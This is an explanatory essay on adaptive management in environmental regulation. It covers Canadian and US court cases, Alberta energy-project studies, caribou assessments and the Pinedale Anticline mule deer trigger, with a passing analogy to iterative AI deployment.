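# Adaptive management as cover for approving risky projects, and the same worry about iterative AI deployment

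## What is adaptive management?

Adaptive management is a method for managing something, typically a river, forest or fishery, when nobody can predict well how it will respond. Managers set objectives, predict what an action will do, carry it out, monitor the results and revise the action on a planned cycle. Practitioners often call this "learning while doing". Since 1993 every major US federal agency in charge of natural resources has committed itself to the method, and the law professors Ruhl and Fischman (2010) wrote in *Adaptive Management in the Courts* that it had become the country's natural resources policy. But they also found that agencies often practice a thin version of the method, and at worst use it as a pretext for putting off hard decisions.

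### Where the idea came from

The name goes back to a 1978 book, *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*, by the ecologist C.S. Holling and his co-authors. They criticized the environmental assessment, the study of a project's likely effects that the law requires before approval. In the United States, the main law requiring these studies is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), and the most detailed version is an environmental impact statement.

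An assessment is a forecast that an agency makes once, before anything has happened. According to Ruhl and Fischman, Holling's group thought this approach suited ecosystems poorly. Ecosystems change even when nobody builds in them, their parts react to one another, and a small disturbance can have a large effect once it passes some threshold. Even a careful forecast can therefore be wrong, and if the process ends with the forecast, nobody is responsible for noticing. Holling's group wanted managers to decide in advance how they would measure success, to keep measuring, and to be willing to change course.

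In a more ambitious version, managers act partly to learn. Ruhl and Fischman cite Carl Walters's *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986) for this version. Managers might, for example, treat several small plots of land differently to see which treatment keeps out invasive species. The argument for this is that some facts about an ecosystem only show up when someone intervenes in it. *Adaptive Management*, the US Department of the Interior's technical guide (Williams, Szaro and Shapiro 2009), says that for many conservation problems, experimenting through management may be the only feasible way to learn enough.

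### The cycle, with a dam as the example

Writers divide the cycle differently. The eight steps below come from a National Research Council committee, including Ruhl, that studied endangered fish in the Klamath River Basin in Oregon and California. In the example, a dam operator must decide how to release water, a standard question in this field. The example's fish and numbers are invented.

1. Define the problem. Young fish have become scarce below the dam and nobody knows why.
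2. Set objectives. The operator wants 200 newly hatched fish per kilometre of river within six years.
3. Establish the baseline. Counts from the past five years average 100.
4. Build models. One biologist thinks silt smothers the eggs. If she is right, a short surge of water each spring will clean the gravel and double the count, and a steady flow will do nothing. Her colleague thinks the eggs dry out whenever the river drops. If he is right, the steady flow will double the count and the surge will do nothing.
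5. Choose the actions. The operator decides to run the surge and the steady flow in alternate years. It also sets a trigger, which is a measured value that, once reached, requires a stated response: if the count falls below 60, the old release pattern returns at once.
6. Carry them out.
7. Monitor. Staff count the year's young fish every autumn, at the same places and in the same way.
8. Evaluate and revise. After six years the surge years average 190 and the steady years 105. The operator adopts the surge, and goes back to the first step with a new question about how big the surge needs to be.

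A correction is a change to an approved activity, or a halt, made because monitoring showed harm or a failed prediction. If the count had dropped below 60 and the operator had gone back to the old releases, that would have been a correction.

Most of the learning in this example depends on the fourth step. The two biologists made different predictions in advance for each release, so the counts could help distinguish between their theories. Without the predictions, an average of 190 would have been good news but little help in choosing between the theories. Even with predictions, a surprising result needs investigation. Williams and colleagues point out that a prediction can fail because the theory was wrong, but also because staff carried out the action badly, the weather changed or the monitoring was poor.

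Williams and colleagues warn against the common belief that adaptive management gives quick results at low cost. They think it is more likely to be slow and expensive. Someone has to pay for the autumn counts in the sixth year as well as the first. In forestry, the effects of a decision may not be measurable for decades, and by then the manager who made it has probably moved on.

### Active, passive, and trial and error

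The dam operator practised active adaptive management, because it deliberately tried different actions to compare them. Biber (2013), in *Adaptive Management and the Future of Environmental Law*, gives a cleaner example. A forest manager does not know whether removing dead timber after a fire helps or hinders regrowth, so she harvests at five burned sites, leaves five others alone and compares the results. She observes all ten sites over the same years, in roughly the same weather. The dam operator has only one river and three years of each release, so a run of wet springs could still mislead it.

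In passive adaptive management, the manager acts on a single best model instead of experimenting. The dam operator would build that model from past records, choose the release with the best predicted results, and then compare the fish counts with the predictions. This is less disruptive and costs less than experimenting, but the operator learns less. If the fish recover, it cannot easily tell whether the new release or the weather was the cause.

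Trial and error uses no model. The operator picks a release that seems reasonable, watches what happens, and tries something else if the result is disappointing. Biber notes that many scholars of adaptive management consider this an entirely different practice, and Williams and colleagues likewise say that monitoring something and occasionally changing it is not adaptive management. A written promise to "monitor and adjust" could describe any of these practices, so a reader has to look for the objectives, the predictions and the planned comparison to know which one a manager has promised.

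### How an ordinary approval works

Suppose a company wants to open a mine on public land. The company or public body that wants a project approved is called the proponent. The agency in charge publishes a draft assessment, and interested groups comment on it and argue for alternatives. The agency then makes its decision, which US lawyers call final agency action, and from that point it has to defend it. Opponents can sue. The court reviews the record the agency had when it decided, and the agency cannot justify the decision with reasons it thought of afterwards.

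A court may apply two kinds of rule. NEPA sets a procedure, so the court asks whether the agency studied the effects properly before it acted. Other statutes set a substantive standard, which is a legal limit on outcomes. For example, under the Endangered Species Act, the US Fish and Wildlife Service advises other federal agencies on whether an action is likely to jeopardise the survival of a protected species. It must make this judgement once, in advance, about effects that may be many years off. It can revisit the judgement only if the federal government still controls the action and new information or a change to the project brings up effects that nobody had considered.

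This system gives agencies a strong motive to settle everything at once. *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management* (Craig and Ruhl, 2014) describes agencies that put every conceivable issue into a single decision, take it through public comment and litigation, and then never revisit it. Reopening the decision would invite another round of both.

Ruhl and Fischman compare the legal view of a decision to flipping a toggle switch. Adaptive management is more like turning a dial a little at a time as information comes in. Courts are better equipped to review a single decision, which has a date, a record and a reason. When an agency approves an adaptive management plan, much of what will happen is still undecided, so the judge has to assess a plan for making later decisions. She has very little to assess it with, because most of the statutes either predate adaptive management or mention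 it only in passing.

If every adjustment under adaptive management meant a new assessment, a new round of comments and perhaps a new lawsuit, an agency would soon stop adjusting, which is why many scholars want the law relaxed. But the formal comment period also gives outsiders a clear right to be heard, and Craig and Ruhl acknowledge that adaptive management replaces it with looser forms of consultation. Substantive standards can restrict experiments too, since one that would teach managers a lot about a rare fish may put the fish at risk. Biber reviewed these complaints about the law but was wary of rewriting it wholesale, because he thinks adaptive management leaves many questions unanswered and flexibility has drawbacks of its own.

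### AM-lite

Ruhl and Fischman coined the name AM-lite for the diluted practice that they kept meeting in court cases. They later gave it a precise description. Fischman and Ruhl (2016), in *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies*, read the US federal court opinions published up to the start of 2015 to see which agency practices judges found most deficient. Three things were missing:

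- clear objectives and processes
- monitoring thresholds, meaning the measured values at which something has to happen
- defined actions that follow when monitoring reaches a threshold

An AM-lite plan for the dam might read, "The operator will monitor fish populations and adjust releases as appropriate." This plan has no target for the number of fish, no threshold for when the count is too low, and no specified change to the releases if that happens, so the operator could follow it fully without ever altering a release.

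Federal rules can produce plans like this. In 2008 the Army Corps of Engineers and the Environmental Protection Agency issued a joint rule for developers who must make up for the wetlands they fill in. The rule requires an adaptive management plan but gives little guidance on its contents. If the replacement wetland does badly, the Corps' district engineer then decides on appropriate measures in consultation with the developer. Ruhl and Fischman object that this leaves officials and permit holders to settle the plan's real content privately after the permit has been issued.

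Fischman and Ruhl class AM-lite as a distinctive form of passive adaptive management that lacks the repeated steps needed to learn from it. The 2010 article attributes agencies' reliance on it mostly to money and politics. Field staff with small budgets do their immediate work and postpone the learning until conditions improve. This explanation is more forgiving than bad faith, but Fischman and Ruhl also worry about a bait and switch, in which agencies cite the literature on the complete method to justify departing from full advance study, then deliver something else. They still think AM-lite can be an effective way to make decisions, provided that agencies design it with more discipline and stop using it to avoid procedures.

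### When the Interior Department says to use it

In March 2007 the US Department of the Interior, whose bureaus manage much of the country's public land, adopted a policy on adaptive management for all of them. Its Order 3270 says that adaptive management is worth considering when:

1. there are consequential decisions to make;
2. there is an opportunity to apply what managers learn;
3. the objectives are clear;
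4. reducing the uncertainty has high value;
5. managers can express the uncertainty as a set of competing, testable models;
6. they can put in place an experimental design and a monitoring system with a reasonable expectation of reducing the uncertainty.

The imaginary dam operator meets all six. The least obvious is the fourth, that knowing more would change what the manager does. If both biologists had recommended the spring surge, there would have been little point in paying to find out which of them was right.

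The second condition excludes decisions that managers can make only once. The guide by Williams and colleagues gives the example of removing a dam from a large river. Building a dam is similar. Managers can reconsider how much water to release each season, but once the valley is flooded, monitoring can do little for whatever lived there. A proponent can therefore have a good adaptive plan for operating a project even though the decision to build it is a risk taken only once.

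Williams and colleagues also advise against adaptive management when nobody has firmly committed money to monitoring. They urge caution when the worst case is unacceptable, such as the extinction of a rare species, but add that thresholds can sometimes prevent that outcome and that doing nothing may be just as risky.

The six conditions are guidance, so an agency does not break the law merely by ignoring them. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Adaptive Management Implementation Policy* (2023) refers staff to the guide for the conditions and repeats its main warnings, but states that it creates no right enforceable in court. Such policies also do not always last. The Bureau of Land Management's *Adaptive Management Science and Policy*, which instructed staff to put the department's policies on climate and adaptive management into practice, is no longer in force, following an executive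 order that rescinded earlier policies.

AI developers make a similar argument for iterative deployment, which means releasing successive AI systems and using what they learn from each to make the next ones safer.

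## How can a promise to adjust win approval for a risky project?

Approval often depends on whether officials expect a project to do "significant" harm. Law professor Arlene Kwasniak's *Adaptive Management in Environmental Assessment and Environmental Management* (2009) describes how this test worked under the Canadian Environmental Assessment Act, Canada's main environmental assessment law in the 2000s. Officials asked whether a project was likely to do significant harm after mitigation, which means measures that prevent, reduce or make up for the harm. If not, they could let the project go ahead. If so, they had to refuse unless they decided that the circumstances justified the harm. A proponent that could not show its project was harmless could therefore still win approval by persuading officials that it would deal with any harm as it arose.

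### The argument in full

Suppose a company wants to dig a mine beside a lake, and nobody knows whether the mine will pollute the water. The company offers to monitor the lake and adjust. Its argument for approval has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The effect on the lake is uncertain.
2. The company will monitor the lake.
3. The monitoring will show any harm in time.
4. Someone will act on the results.
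5. The action will work.
6. So the effect on the lake need not count as significant now.

The first premise is usually true, but on its own it counts against the mine, since an uncertain effect may turn out to be terrible. The case for approval rests on the other four premises. They are also predictions, and some are about what people will do. Knowing a lot about lakes doesn't help much in predicting whether the company will still be paying for water tests in fifteen years, or whether an official will order a change that costs the company money.

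Monitoring may be too limited to show anything. Biber notes that good monitoring often has to be continuous and at a scale that fits the question, and that outsiders struggle to tell good monitoring from bad. Even well-run monitoring may be too slow. Water quality at bathing beaches can change within minutes, but the usual tests take one or two days. Biber cites an analysis of Huntington Beach in California that found an error rate of up to 40% in public warnings about contamination. Sardine and anchovy populations vary so much that biologists may be unable to tell when one is about to collapse.

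A government cannot make a company change its methods merely because a prediction failed. Officials need the legal power to act on the results. Kwasniak points out that either the statute must let them reopen the approval, or the permit must be flexible enough for them to change its conditions. They also need a remedy, since closing the mine would stop new pollution but might not clean the lake.

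Officials who approve the mine on this argument have found only that the harm will be small if several later events go well.

### A winter road through a national park

Two Canadian court decisions state the argument unusually openly. The earlier one concerned a proposed winter road in Wood Buffalo National Park, which covers nearly 45,000 square kilometres and has the world's largest herd of free-roaming bison. The Thebacha Road Society, a local non-profit, wanted to build the 118-kilometre road mostly out of compacted snow and ice, along the route of a road abandoned in 1960. Planners expected about 20 vehicles a day for roughly four months a year. The road would connect small, very isolated Aboriginal communities that had only basic services.

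The Canadian Parks and Wilderness Society objected because it feared that the road would draw bison into traffic and help them wander out of the park, where ranchers might shoot them, and that vehicles would bring in weeds. The minister in charge of parks approved the road in May 2001. She considered any harm insignificant, partly because few people would use the road and partly because staff would monitor it and handle unforeseen problems through "adaptive management".

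In *Canadian Parks and Wilderness Society v. Canada (Minister of Canadian Heritage)* (2003), three judges of the Federal Court of Appeal upheld the minister's decision. Justice Evans wrote that adaptive management responds to the difficulty of predicting all of a project's effects, and that it counters the "potentially paralysing effects of the precautionary principle" on useful projects.

How much paralysis adaptive management needs to counter depends on what the precautionary principle requires. Evans described a strict version, under which a project that may cause serious environmental harm should not go ahead, even if nobody can show that the harm will happen. Almost any large project may cause serious harm, so this version would stop a great many. Under the milder version in the 1990 Bergen Declaration, which Canadian judges have also used, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason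 to postpone protective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A government can follow that version and still approve many risky projects.

The road was a good candidate for adjustment because it was narrow, followed an old clearing and would mostly melt every spring. Under its agreement with the road society, Parks Canada could suspend or close the road if the society broke the terms. As the Federal Court of Appeal described it, this power depended on a breach, so Parks Canada could not have used it if the bison declined while the society kept every term.

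The judges asked only whether the approval was "patently unreasonable", the most lenient test available to them. They did not decide that the monitoring would work. The environmental group also worried that once the winter road was open, the pressure for an all-season road would be hard to resist. Monitoring could do little about that pressure. The minister had said she would not approve an all-season road, but the town of Fort Smith had already proposed one.

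### The Kearl oil sands mine

Five years later, Evans's remark about paralysis helped a far larger project. Imperial Oil wanted to dig four open pits north of Fort McMurray in Alberta and mine them until 2060 for bitumen, a heavy, tar-like oil. A review panel heard evidence for 16 days in 2006. It then recommended approval, concluding that the mine was unlikely to do significant harm if the company carried out the proposed measures. The Pembina Institute and three other environmental groups challenged the panel's report.

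In the Federal Court's *Pembina Institute for Appropriate Development v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2008), Justice Tremblay-Lamer quoted Evans and drew from him the general rule that adaptive management permits projects with uncertain and potentially harmful effects to proceed under flexible strategies that can respond to new information. She required that "sufficient information" about the effects and possible mitigation already exist. She also accepted from earlier cases that hopes for future research do not count as mitigation. These limits are sensible, but the way she applied them is a problem.

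Imperial Oil planned to turn mined-out pits into end pit lakes. It would put the last of its tailings, the waste left after extracting the bitumen, into a pit and cover them with several metres of fresh water. In theory, the pit would become a lake with fish in it. The lakes would begin operating only when the mine closed, some 60 years later. The panel accepted them as feasible based on computer models and recommended a physical test in the meantime. The judge agreed, and wrote that the uncertainty was not enough to "paralyze the entire project".

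The mine would also destroy peatlands, and nobody was sure how to rebuild them. People had considerable experience rebuilding marshes, and Imperial Oil planned about 900 hectares of marsh. Because the Act counted replacement as a form of mitigation, the judge thought this was enough for adaptive management to deal with the rest, even though marshes are a different kind of wetland from the peatlands that would be lost.

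The ruling on the yellow rail, a marsh bird on Canada's list of species at risk, is the hardest part of the judgment to reconcile with her condition. The site had 1,093 hectares of fen that might suit the bird. The federal government told the panel that nobody knew how large or widespread the local population was, which made it difficult to predict the mine's effect or recommend mitigation. Its environment department was also concerned that nobody could restore the habitat with current technology. The panel recommended approval anyway, along with a regional review within two years. Tremblay-Lamer agreed that further study is not mitigation, but held that the panel had not treated it as mitigation and had acted reasonably on the information it had.

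No one had settled how much damage to the region would be too much, either. A voluntary partnership of companies, governments and community groups was supposed to identify environmental thresholds before the damage from oil sands became irreversible. The panel was deeply concerned that the partnership kept missing its deadlines. It said Alberta's environment department should step in if a management plan was not ready by March 2008, more than a year after the panel recommended approval.

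The groups won on one point, greenhouse gases. The mine would emit about as much each year as 800,000 cars. The panel had supported targets that limit emissions per barrel, but total emissions can still rise under such targets as production grows, and the panel never explained why the effect would be insignificant. The Federal Court sent the question back to the same panel for an explanation and left the rest of the assessment in place. The federal fisheries department withdrew its authorisation because the assessment was now incomplete, but reissued it on 6 June 2008, three months after the judgment, according to ABlawg's *Back on track to socio-ecological ruin*. Mondaq's *Court sends Kearl decision back for clarification of rationale*, written for business readers, presented the case as confirming that uncertainty is normal in environmental assessment and "a factor to be managed".

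### Kwasniak's criticism

Kwasniak (2010), in *Use and Abuse of Adaptive Management in Environmental Assessment Law and Practice*, argues that Tremblay-Lamer misread the Act. Parliament had mentioned adaptive management only once, in a 2003 amendment about follow-up, the monitoring done after approval. But mitigation had to be technically and economically feasible when officials assessed the project. On this reading, adaptive management can help when a well-founded prediction later fails, but it cannot substitute for mitigation when nobody yet knows how to prevent the harm.

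Kwasniak also objects to the use of the winter road case, because the judges there were reviewing the minister's duties under the parks statute, not the assessment Act. The assessment Act required officials to apply precaution in everything they did, including follow-up. She concludes that adaptive management could not offset the precautionary principle. If anything, precaution should lead officials to demand more follow-up. When officials were still unsure after a basic assessment whether a project would do significant harm, the Act required them to send it to a more thorough review before it could be approved.

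The legal points rest on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Kwasniak imagines a factory that discharges a chemical into a lake, which the best science shows to be safe. Years later someone invents a second chemical, and the two turn out to be harmful together. Nobody could have foreseen this, and adaptive management gives the regulator a way to respond. At Kearl, however, everyone knew from the start that the end pit lakes might fail. In her view, Imperial Oil was proposing trial and error and calling it adaptive management.

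The legal argument seems strong, but the distinction is less convincing. Managers often use adaptive management because they don't know which of several measures will work, like the dam operator with its two release patterns. Kwasniak herself describes active adaptive management as starting from that question. Kearl was different because the company would dig up the peatland before learning whether it could replace it.

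Officials could also have approved the project more openly by calling the harm significant but justified. Kwasniak grants that an adaptive management plan might, in theory, form part of the justification. Ministers would then have had to accept that the harm was probably significant and argue that the project's merits justified it. Calling the harm insignificant because someone would manage it later let them avoid making that argument.

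### What the promise is worth

A project's expected value, the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities, can depend heavily on the chance that correction succeeds. Suppose a project brings a benefit of 100 and has a 30% chance of causing harm of 800, which successful correction would cut to 100.

With no correction, the expected value is 100 − (0.3 × 800) = −140, and officials should refuse. If correction is certain, the expected value is 100 − (0.3 × 100) = +70, and they should approve. So a promise to adjust can make a bad project look good if officials treat the promise as certain to be kept.

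In practice, correction requires someone to detect the harm, someone to decide to act, and the remedy to work. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three succeed 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the time. Correction prevents 700 of harm in the 30% of cases where harm occurs, so certain correction is worth 210, and a 51% chance of it is worth about 108. That raises the project's expected value from −140 to about −32.

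| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance of correction | Expected value of the project |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | +70 |
| 90% | 73% | +13 |
| 80% | 51% | −32 |
| 70% | 34% | −68 |

The project breaks even when the chance of correction is about 67%, which requires each of the three steps to succeed about 87% of the time. If each succeeds 80% of the time, the monitoring staff can truthfully say that they will probably notice any harm, the regulator that she will probably act, and the engineers that they can probably fix it. But the chance that all three steps succeed is only about 51%, so the project is still a bad bet.

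The result depends on whether the three failures are independent. If they always came together, in the same badly run projects, correction would succeed 80% of the time and the project would be worth +28. If they never overlapped, correction would succeed only 40% of the time and the value would fall to −56. Officials seldom know which of these is closer to the truth, and they don't know the 80% either. The example shows that officials need some estimate of the chance of correction before they rely on it, though it cannot show that any real project should have failed.

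### Why correction gets harder after approval

Those percentages are not fixed on the day of approval. Several things tend to lower them afterwards.

Problems are harder to detect when the money for monitoring runs out. Biber argues that short-sighted legislatures and agencies find it hard to commit to long monitoring programmes, and that agency scientists gain little professionally from running them. An agency with several objectives may not want the data at all. If it has to promote drilling as well as protect wildlife, a careful wildlife count could make drilling harder to promote.

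The operator often collects the data, too. At Kearl, the panel expected Imperial Oil to survey for yellow rails before development and to test its own end pit lakes. There are good reasons for this, since the company knows the site and ought to pay. But a company that monitors its own project has some choice over where and how often to sample, and it stands to lose money if it finds harm. It can miss harm by sampling too little, without falsifying anything.

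Good data can also arrive too late to be used. Biber cites research on gas leasing around Pinedale, Wyoming, where political pressure for quick approvals led to a massive expansion of drilling before any monitoring results could affect the decisions.

Money already spent also makes it harder to justify closing a project. Suppose the benefit of 100 in the example is what remains from 400 in revenue after 300 in construction costs. Before construction, refusal gives up 100 and avoids a possible harm of 800, so without correction it makes sense to refuse if the chance of harm is above 12.5%. After construction, the 300 can't be recovered. Closing the project gives up 400 and prevents 700 of harm, so it makes sense only if the chance of harm is above 57%. A regulator who puts the chance at 50% would be right to refuse the project before construction but to leave it running afterward. The company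 has even less reason to close, because it loses the revenue while other people bear most of the harm. A cheaper correction would need less evidence, which is one reason to work out the options before construction starts.

The same uncertainty can therefore help a project both before approval, when nobody can show that the harm will be significant, and afterwards, when nobody can show that the harm is real or that the project caused it. Biber describes how opponents of change rely on the uncertainty that almost always remains in monitoring data. At Glen Canyon Dam on the Colorado River, power and water interests used this uncertainty to argue against new ways of running the dam. Critics, including the legal scholar Alejandro Camacho, also blame a decision-making structure that gave those interests an effective veto.

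According to research that Biber cites, fisheries policymakers who receive a range of estimates for a fish stock consistently choose the ones that allow the most fishing. Some fisheries scientists think this happened with the cod fishery off Atlantic Canada, once among the largest in the world. Scientists and policymakers kept drawing the most hopeful conclusion from the data until the collapse was too obvious to deny.

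Vague wording makes approval easier to win. A promise to "adjust as appropriate" can settle a dispute at the approval stage, because the company expects small changes and its opponents expect large ones. They still disagree about whether the mine or the lake matters more, and the dispute returns with the first bad result, when the company already has its permit. Biber notes that most fights over natural resources involve conflicting goals, which better data cannot resolve. He cites the legal scholar Holly Doremus, who warns that agencies may exploit the flexibility, using adaptive management as cover for other agendas without practising it.

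Outsiders also struggle to hold anyone to the promise. The costs of a correction fall heavily on one company, which will follow every meeting, while the benefits are spread thinly over many people. Those people will find it harder to organise around twenty small adjustments over twenty years than around one large public decision. They may also come to accept a poorer lake as normal and judge further decline against it.

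### The case for adaptive management anyway

Refusing a project also has drawbacks. If the minister had rejected the winter road, the communities in the park would have stayed cut off. In the numerical example, a regulator who refuses a project that somebody would reliably have corrected gives up an expected 70. Demanding certainty would be worse, since no assessment can provide it. Tremblay-Lamer also worried that if companies could propose only techniques with a track record, nobody would develop better ones, including some that might benefit the environment.

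The most forthright defence of adaptive management is Ruhl (2009), *It's Time to Learn to Live With Adaptive Management*, whose subtitle adds that we don't have a choice. Ruhl calls the critics' charges legitimate, including the charge that agencies will put off tough decisions and then never make them. But he thinks the usual alternative has also failed, because decades of impact statements, public comment and lawsuits have made little progress against invasive species, polluted runoff or habitat loss. He argues that climate change is harder still because agencies cannot even claim to know what will happen.

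Ruhl attributes adaptive management's poor record to the lawsuits and political fights that follow any change, rather than to bad faith. Agencies know how to run proper experiments, he writes, but these conflicts deter them. He also observes that industry fears adaptive management as much as environmental groups do, because both would lose gains that a fixed decision secures for them. This counts against the view that adaptive management simply benefits developers.

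His argument is most persuasive about problems that already exist. He was writing about a presidential order to restore Chesapeake Bay, which was in bad shape and getting worse. Managers couldn't avoid the problem, so they had to act on poor information and correct themselves as they went. A new mine is different because officials can refuse it, delay it or approve a smaller one while they learn more, so claiming to have no choice is a poor reason to approve it.

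Ruhl admits that he has no blueprint for the new administrative law he wants, which would let agencies make mistakes and still be held accountable for them. Without such law, the case for approving a risky project on a promise to adjust depends on how often someone detects the harm, tries to correct it and succeeds. To find that out, researchers have to go back to projects years after their approval, as some have done in Alberta.

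## Did the promised corrections come at mines and gas fields?

Martin Olszynski, a law professor in Calgary, suspected for years that companies in Canada seldom carried out the adaptive management they promised, but he had no data to show it. So he followed thirteen energy projects in Alberta from proposal to approval to reporting. *Assessing Adaptive Management in Alberta's Energy Resource Sector* (Olszynski, 2017) reports poor results at every stage.

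### Thirteen energy projects in Alberta

The sample was two coal mines, three oil sands mines and eight in situ operations, which bring bitumen up through wells instead of digging it out. For each project, the company had offered adaptive management for at least one environmental problem. Olszynski collected the impact statements, assessment reports, approvals and required follow-up reports through freedom of information requests, public documents and correspondence with the regulator. He could then compare what each company promised, what its approval required and what it later reported.

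When proposing projects, most companies described adaptive management as a routine strategy that guarantees effective mitigation. Olszynski checked their plans against a six-step version of the adaptive management cycle and found almost all the steps missing or incomplete. The companies paid little or no attention to experimental design.

Shell's Jackpine oil sands mine is a good example of how such a promise gets through a review. Shell wanted to expand the mine's output by half, to 47,700 cubic metres of bitumen a day. In July 2013 a joint federal and provincial panel concluded that the expansion was in the public interest. In ABlawg's *Shell Jackpine JRP Report*, Olszynski found at least five subjects on which the panel's report invoked adaptive management, including air quality, fish habitat and end pit lakes, which were unproven and which Imperial Oil had also proposed at Kearl. Shell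 told the panel that adaptive management "is not about having fully developed lists of alternatives at all times". The Athabasca Chipewyan First Nation complained that adaptive management was often only a general commitment to do something if necessary. The panel acknowledged such concerns without really answering them, and found that the lakes were unlikely to do significant harm.

Olszynski argues that learning about harm is different from preventing it. Shell could build a lake, monitor it perfectly and discover that no known treatment makes the water safe. This would count as successful adaptive management because Shell would have resolved the uncertainty, but the lake would still be toxic. He contrasts Jackpine with the 2011 panel on the Lower Churchill hydroelectric project, which concluded that adaptive management, unlike mitigation, cannot reduce an otherwise significant effect.

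In other respects the Jackpine panel was more careful than its predecessors. It found that the mine would probably do significant harm to wetlands, biodiversity and some species at risk, but argued that the project was worth it. It recommended that Alberta require Shell to report any harm that monitoring revealed and how the company responded. It also recommended that the federal government set thresholds for individual fish species.

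Olszynski found "a yawning gap" between the problems for which companies had proposed adaptive management and those for which their approvals required it. Where an approval did require it, the terms were generally vague and seemingly unenforceable. Suncor's Fort Hills oil sands mine was the one exception to the gap, which suggests that a regulator can write a company's promises into its approval. But Olszynski also reports that none of the projects showed much actual learning, and he makes no exception for Fort Hills.

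The follow-up reports, the last place a correction could have appeared, either contained no adaptive management or described something barely distinguishable from ordinary compliance monitoring, such as checking noise against a legal limit. A regulator can use a noise reading to check whether the company obeyed the limit, but not whether the limit protects the animals nearby. Olszynski's summary describes no case in which a bad result led a company to change how it operated.

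This evidence is limited. Thirteen projects in one province's energy industry are a small sample, and every company in it had promised adaptive management, so they can't be compared with companies that hadn't. The sample's size is also not entirely clear, because Olszynski describes five mines but his chart of promises and approvals names seven. He studied documents, so he could have missed corrections that companies made but didn't report. Some promises, such as the end pit lakes, had not yet come due.

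Still, if the reports don't show what a company learned or changed, the regulator can't easily tell whether it kept its promise. Collecting more data does not necessarily help. According to an expert review reported by The Narwhal, the government monitoring programmes for the oil sands had gathered data on air, water, wildlife and land but had largely failed to analyse them.

### How common the promise is

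Olszynski also estimated that roughly 90% of the projects then listed on the Canadian Environmental Assessment Registry, the federal government's public list of assessments, referred to adaptive management at least once in connection with mitigation. Maksimovic (2023), in *Adaptive Management in Policy and Regulatory Regimes*, puts the share at 91%. The Alberta companies were therefore making a very common promise, although a single reference was enough for a project to count, and the figures don't show what companies did afterwards.

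To find out what governments tell companies to do, Maksimovic read 62 policies in Alberta and British Columbia on water and wastewater from shale gas, which companies release by fracturing rock underground. Thirty-four mentioned adaptive management, but only 11 defined it and none contained all six steps of the cycle. All but one of the 34 referred to it only in general terms. She then went through 7,050 subsections of the statutes and regulations behind the policies, and monitoring was the only part of the cycle they explicitly mentioned.

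This is AM-lite in government policy, before any company has written a plan. Maksimovic mainly blames the laws, which consist overwhelmingly of fixed instructions and leave little room for changing course. She notes exceptions such as British Columbia's Water Sustainability Act, which provides for reviews of water licences every 30 years, though that interval is long if a river is drying up.

*Extirpation despite regulation?* (Collard, Dempsey and Holmberg, 2020) covers more projects, but the promises are broader. It examines 65 Canadian assessments, decided between 1995 and 2017, of projects that might significantly harm caribou. Governments approved all but one, Kemess North, a proposed gold and copper mine in British Columbia. The panel objected to the mine because of water pollution and expected no significant effect on regional caribou herds.

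All but five of the assessments promised measures to limit the harm to caribou, such as buffer zones around calving grounds or a pause in construction during calving. Assessors usually called the harm insignificant because of these measures. At the Brule coal mine, they expected the area to lose all of its moderately high-quality caribou habitat and still found the impact insignificant. In eight cases, governments accepted that the harm would be significant but decided that jobs and tax revenue justified it.

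The 98% approval rate is weaker evidence of lax review than it seems, because Collard and colleagues excluded projects that companies had withdrawn, which may include some of the worst, and because a project can improve a good deal during an assessment. The larger problem is that they found almost no peer-reviewed studies of whether the promised measures work, while 28 of Canada's 57 caribou populations were in decline.

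More recent work describes the same pattern further north. Carleton University's *Mining, Caribou, and Impact Assessment in Unceded Kaska Dena Territory, Yukon* (2026) summarises a review by Emilie Cameron and Fiona Doyle of 92 projects between 2006 and 2024, all but two of them mineral exploration. The Yukon government approved every project it ruled on, including some whose predicted effects on caribou were "unmitigable". In Nunavut, according to *Can Environmental Assessment Protect Caribou?*, every assessment from 1999 to 2019 eventually concluded that the effects on caribou were not significant, although officials had at first rejected some proposals.

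### A numerical trigger at the Pinedale Anticline

An obvious remedy for vague promises is to include a number. The Bureau of Land Management did this at the Pinedale Anticline, the Wyoming gas field where, as Biber described, drilling had expanded before monitoring could influence it. Mule deer winter on the Mesa, a sagebrush plateau in the field, and according to High Country News there were once 5,000 to 6,000 of them.

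In 2008 the agency allowed 4,399 more wells and lifted its restrictions on winter drilling. In exchange, the companies agreed to concentrate their drilling and to leave 64% of the area alone for five years. They also built a pipeline that would remove up to 165,000 truck trips a year. These measures gave the deer some immediate protection that didn't depend on later monitoring results.

The agency also set a trigger. Its baseline was 2,856 deer, the average of the counts for the winters of 2004–05 and 2005–06. If the number on the Mesa fell by 15% relative to the Sublette herd, the larger population to which these deer belong, the agency would have to respond. The comparison was supposed to separate the effects of drilling from those of hard winters, which kill deer everywhere. A draft of the agency's *Wildlife Monitoring and Mitigation Matrix* lists the responses in order:

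1. protect land on the flanks of the field, for example through voluntary lease suspensions;
2. improve habitat, initially three acres for every acre disturbed;
3. buy conservation easements (legal limits on developing a piece of land) or other property rights, on or off the site;
4. recommend changes to the layout or pace of drilling, for the companies and the agency to consider.

The drafters wrote that this order of responses provided "certainty for the Operators", because nobody would consider changing operations until the other options had run out, which they expected to take several years. University of Colorado Boulder's *Mitigation planning following monitoring*, an entry in a database of drilling practices, quotes the same wording of the fourth response from the final impact statement. Even at the end of the list, the agency had committed only to recommending a change.

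The counts below come from *Mule Deer Monitoring in the Pinedale Anticline Project Area* (Sawyer and Nielson, 2016), except the 2022 count, which comes from a local newspaper, the Pinedale Roundup. The gap is the change on the Mesa minus the change in the whole herd.

| Winter | Deer on the Mesa | Change from baseline | Change in whole herd | Gap, in percentage points | Past the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
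| 2008–09 | 3,850 | +35% | +11% | +24 | No |
| 2009–10 | 2,088 | −27% | +2% | −29 | Yes |
| 2010–11 | 2,318 | −19% | −3% | −16 | Yes |
| 2011–12 | 2,553 | −11% | −15% | +4 | No |
| 2013–14 | 2,405 | −16% | −5% | −11 | No |
| 2015–16 | 3,030 | +6% | +24% | −18 | No answer given |
| 2021–22 | 1,787 | −37% | −10% | −27 | Yes |

(Sawyer and Nielson print −25 for 2009–10 and the newspaper printed a net fall of 17% for 2022. Neither matches the subtraction, but both are past the trigger.)

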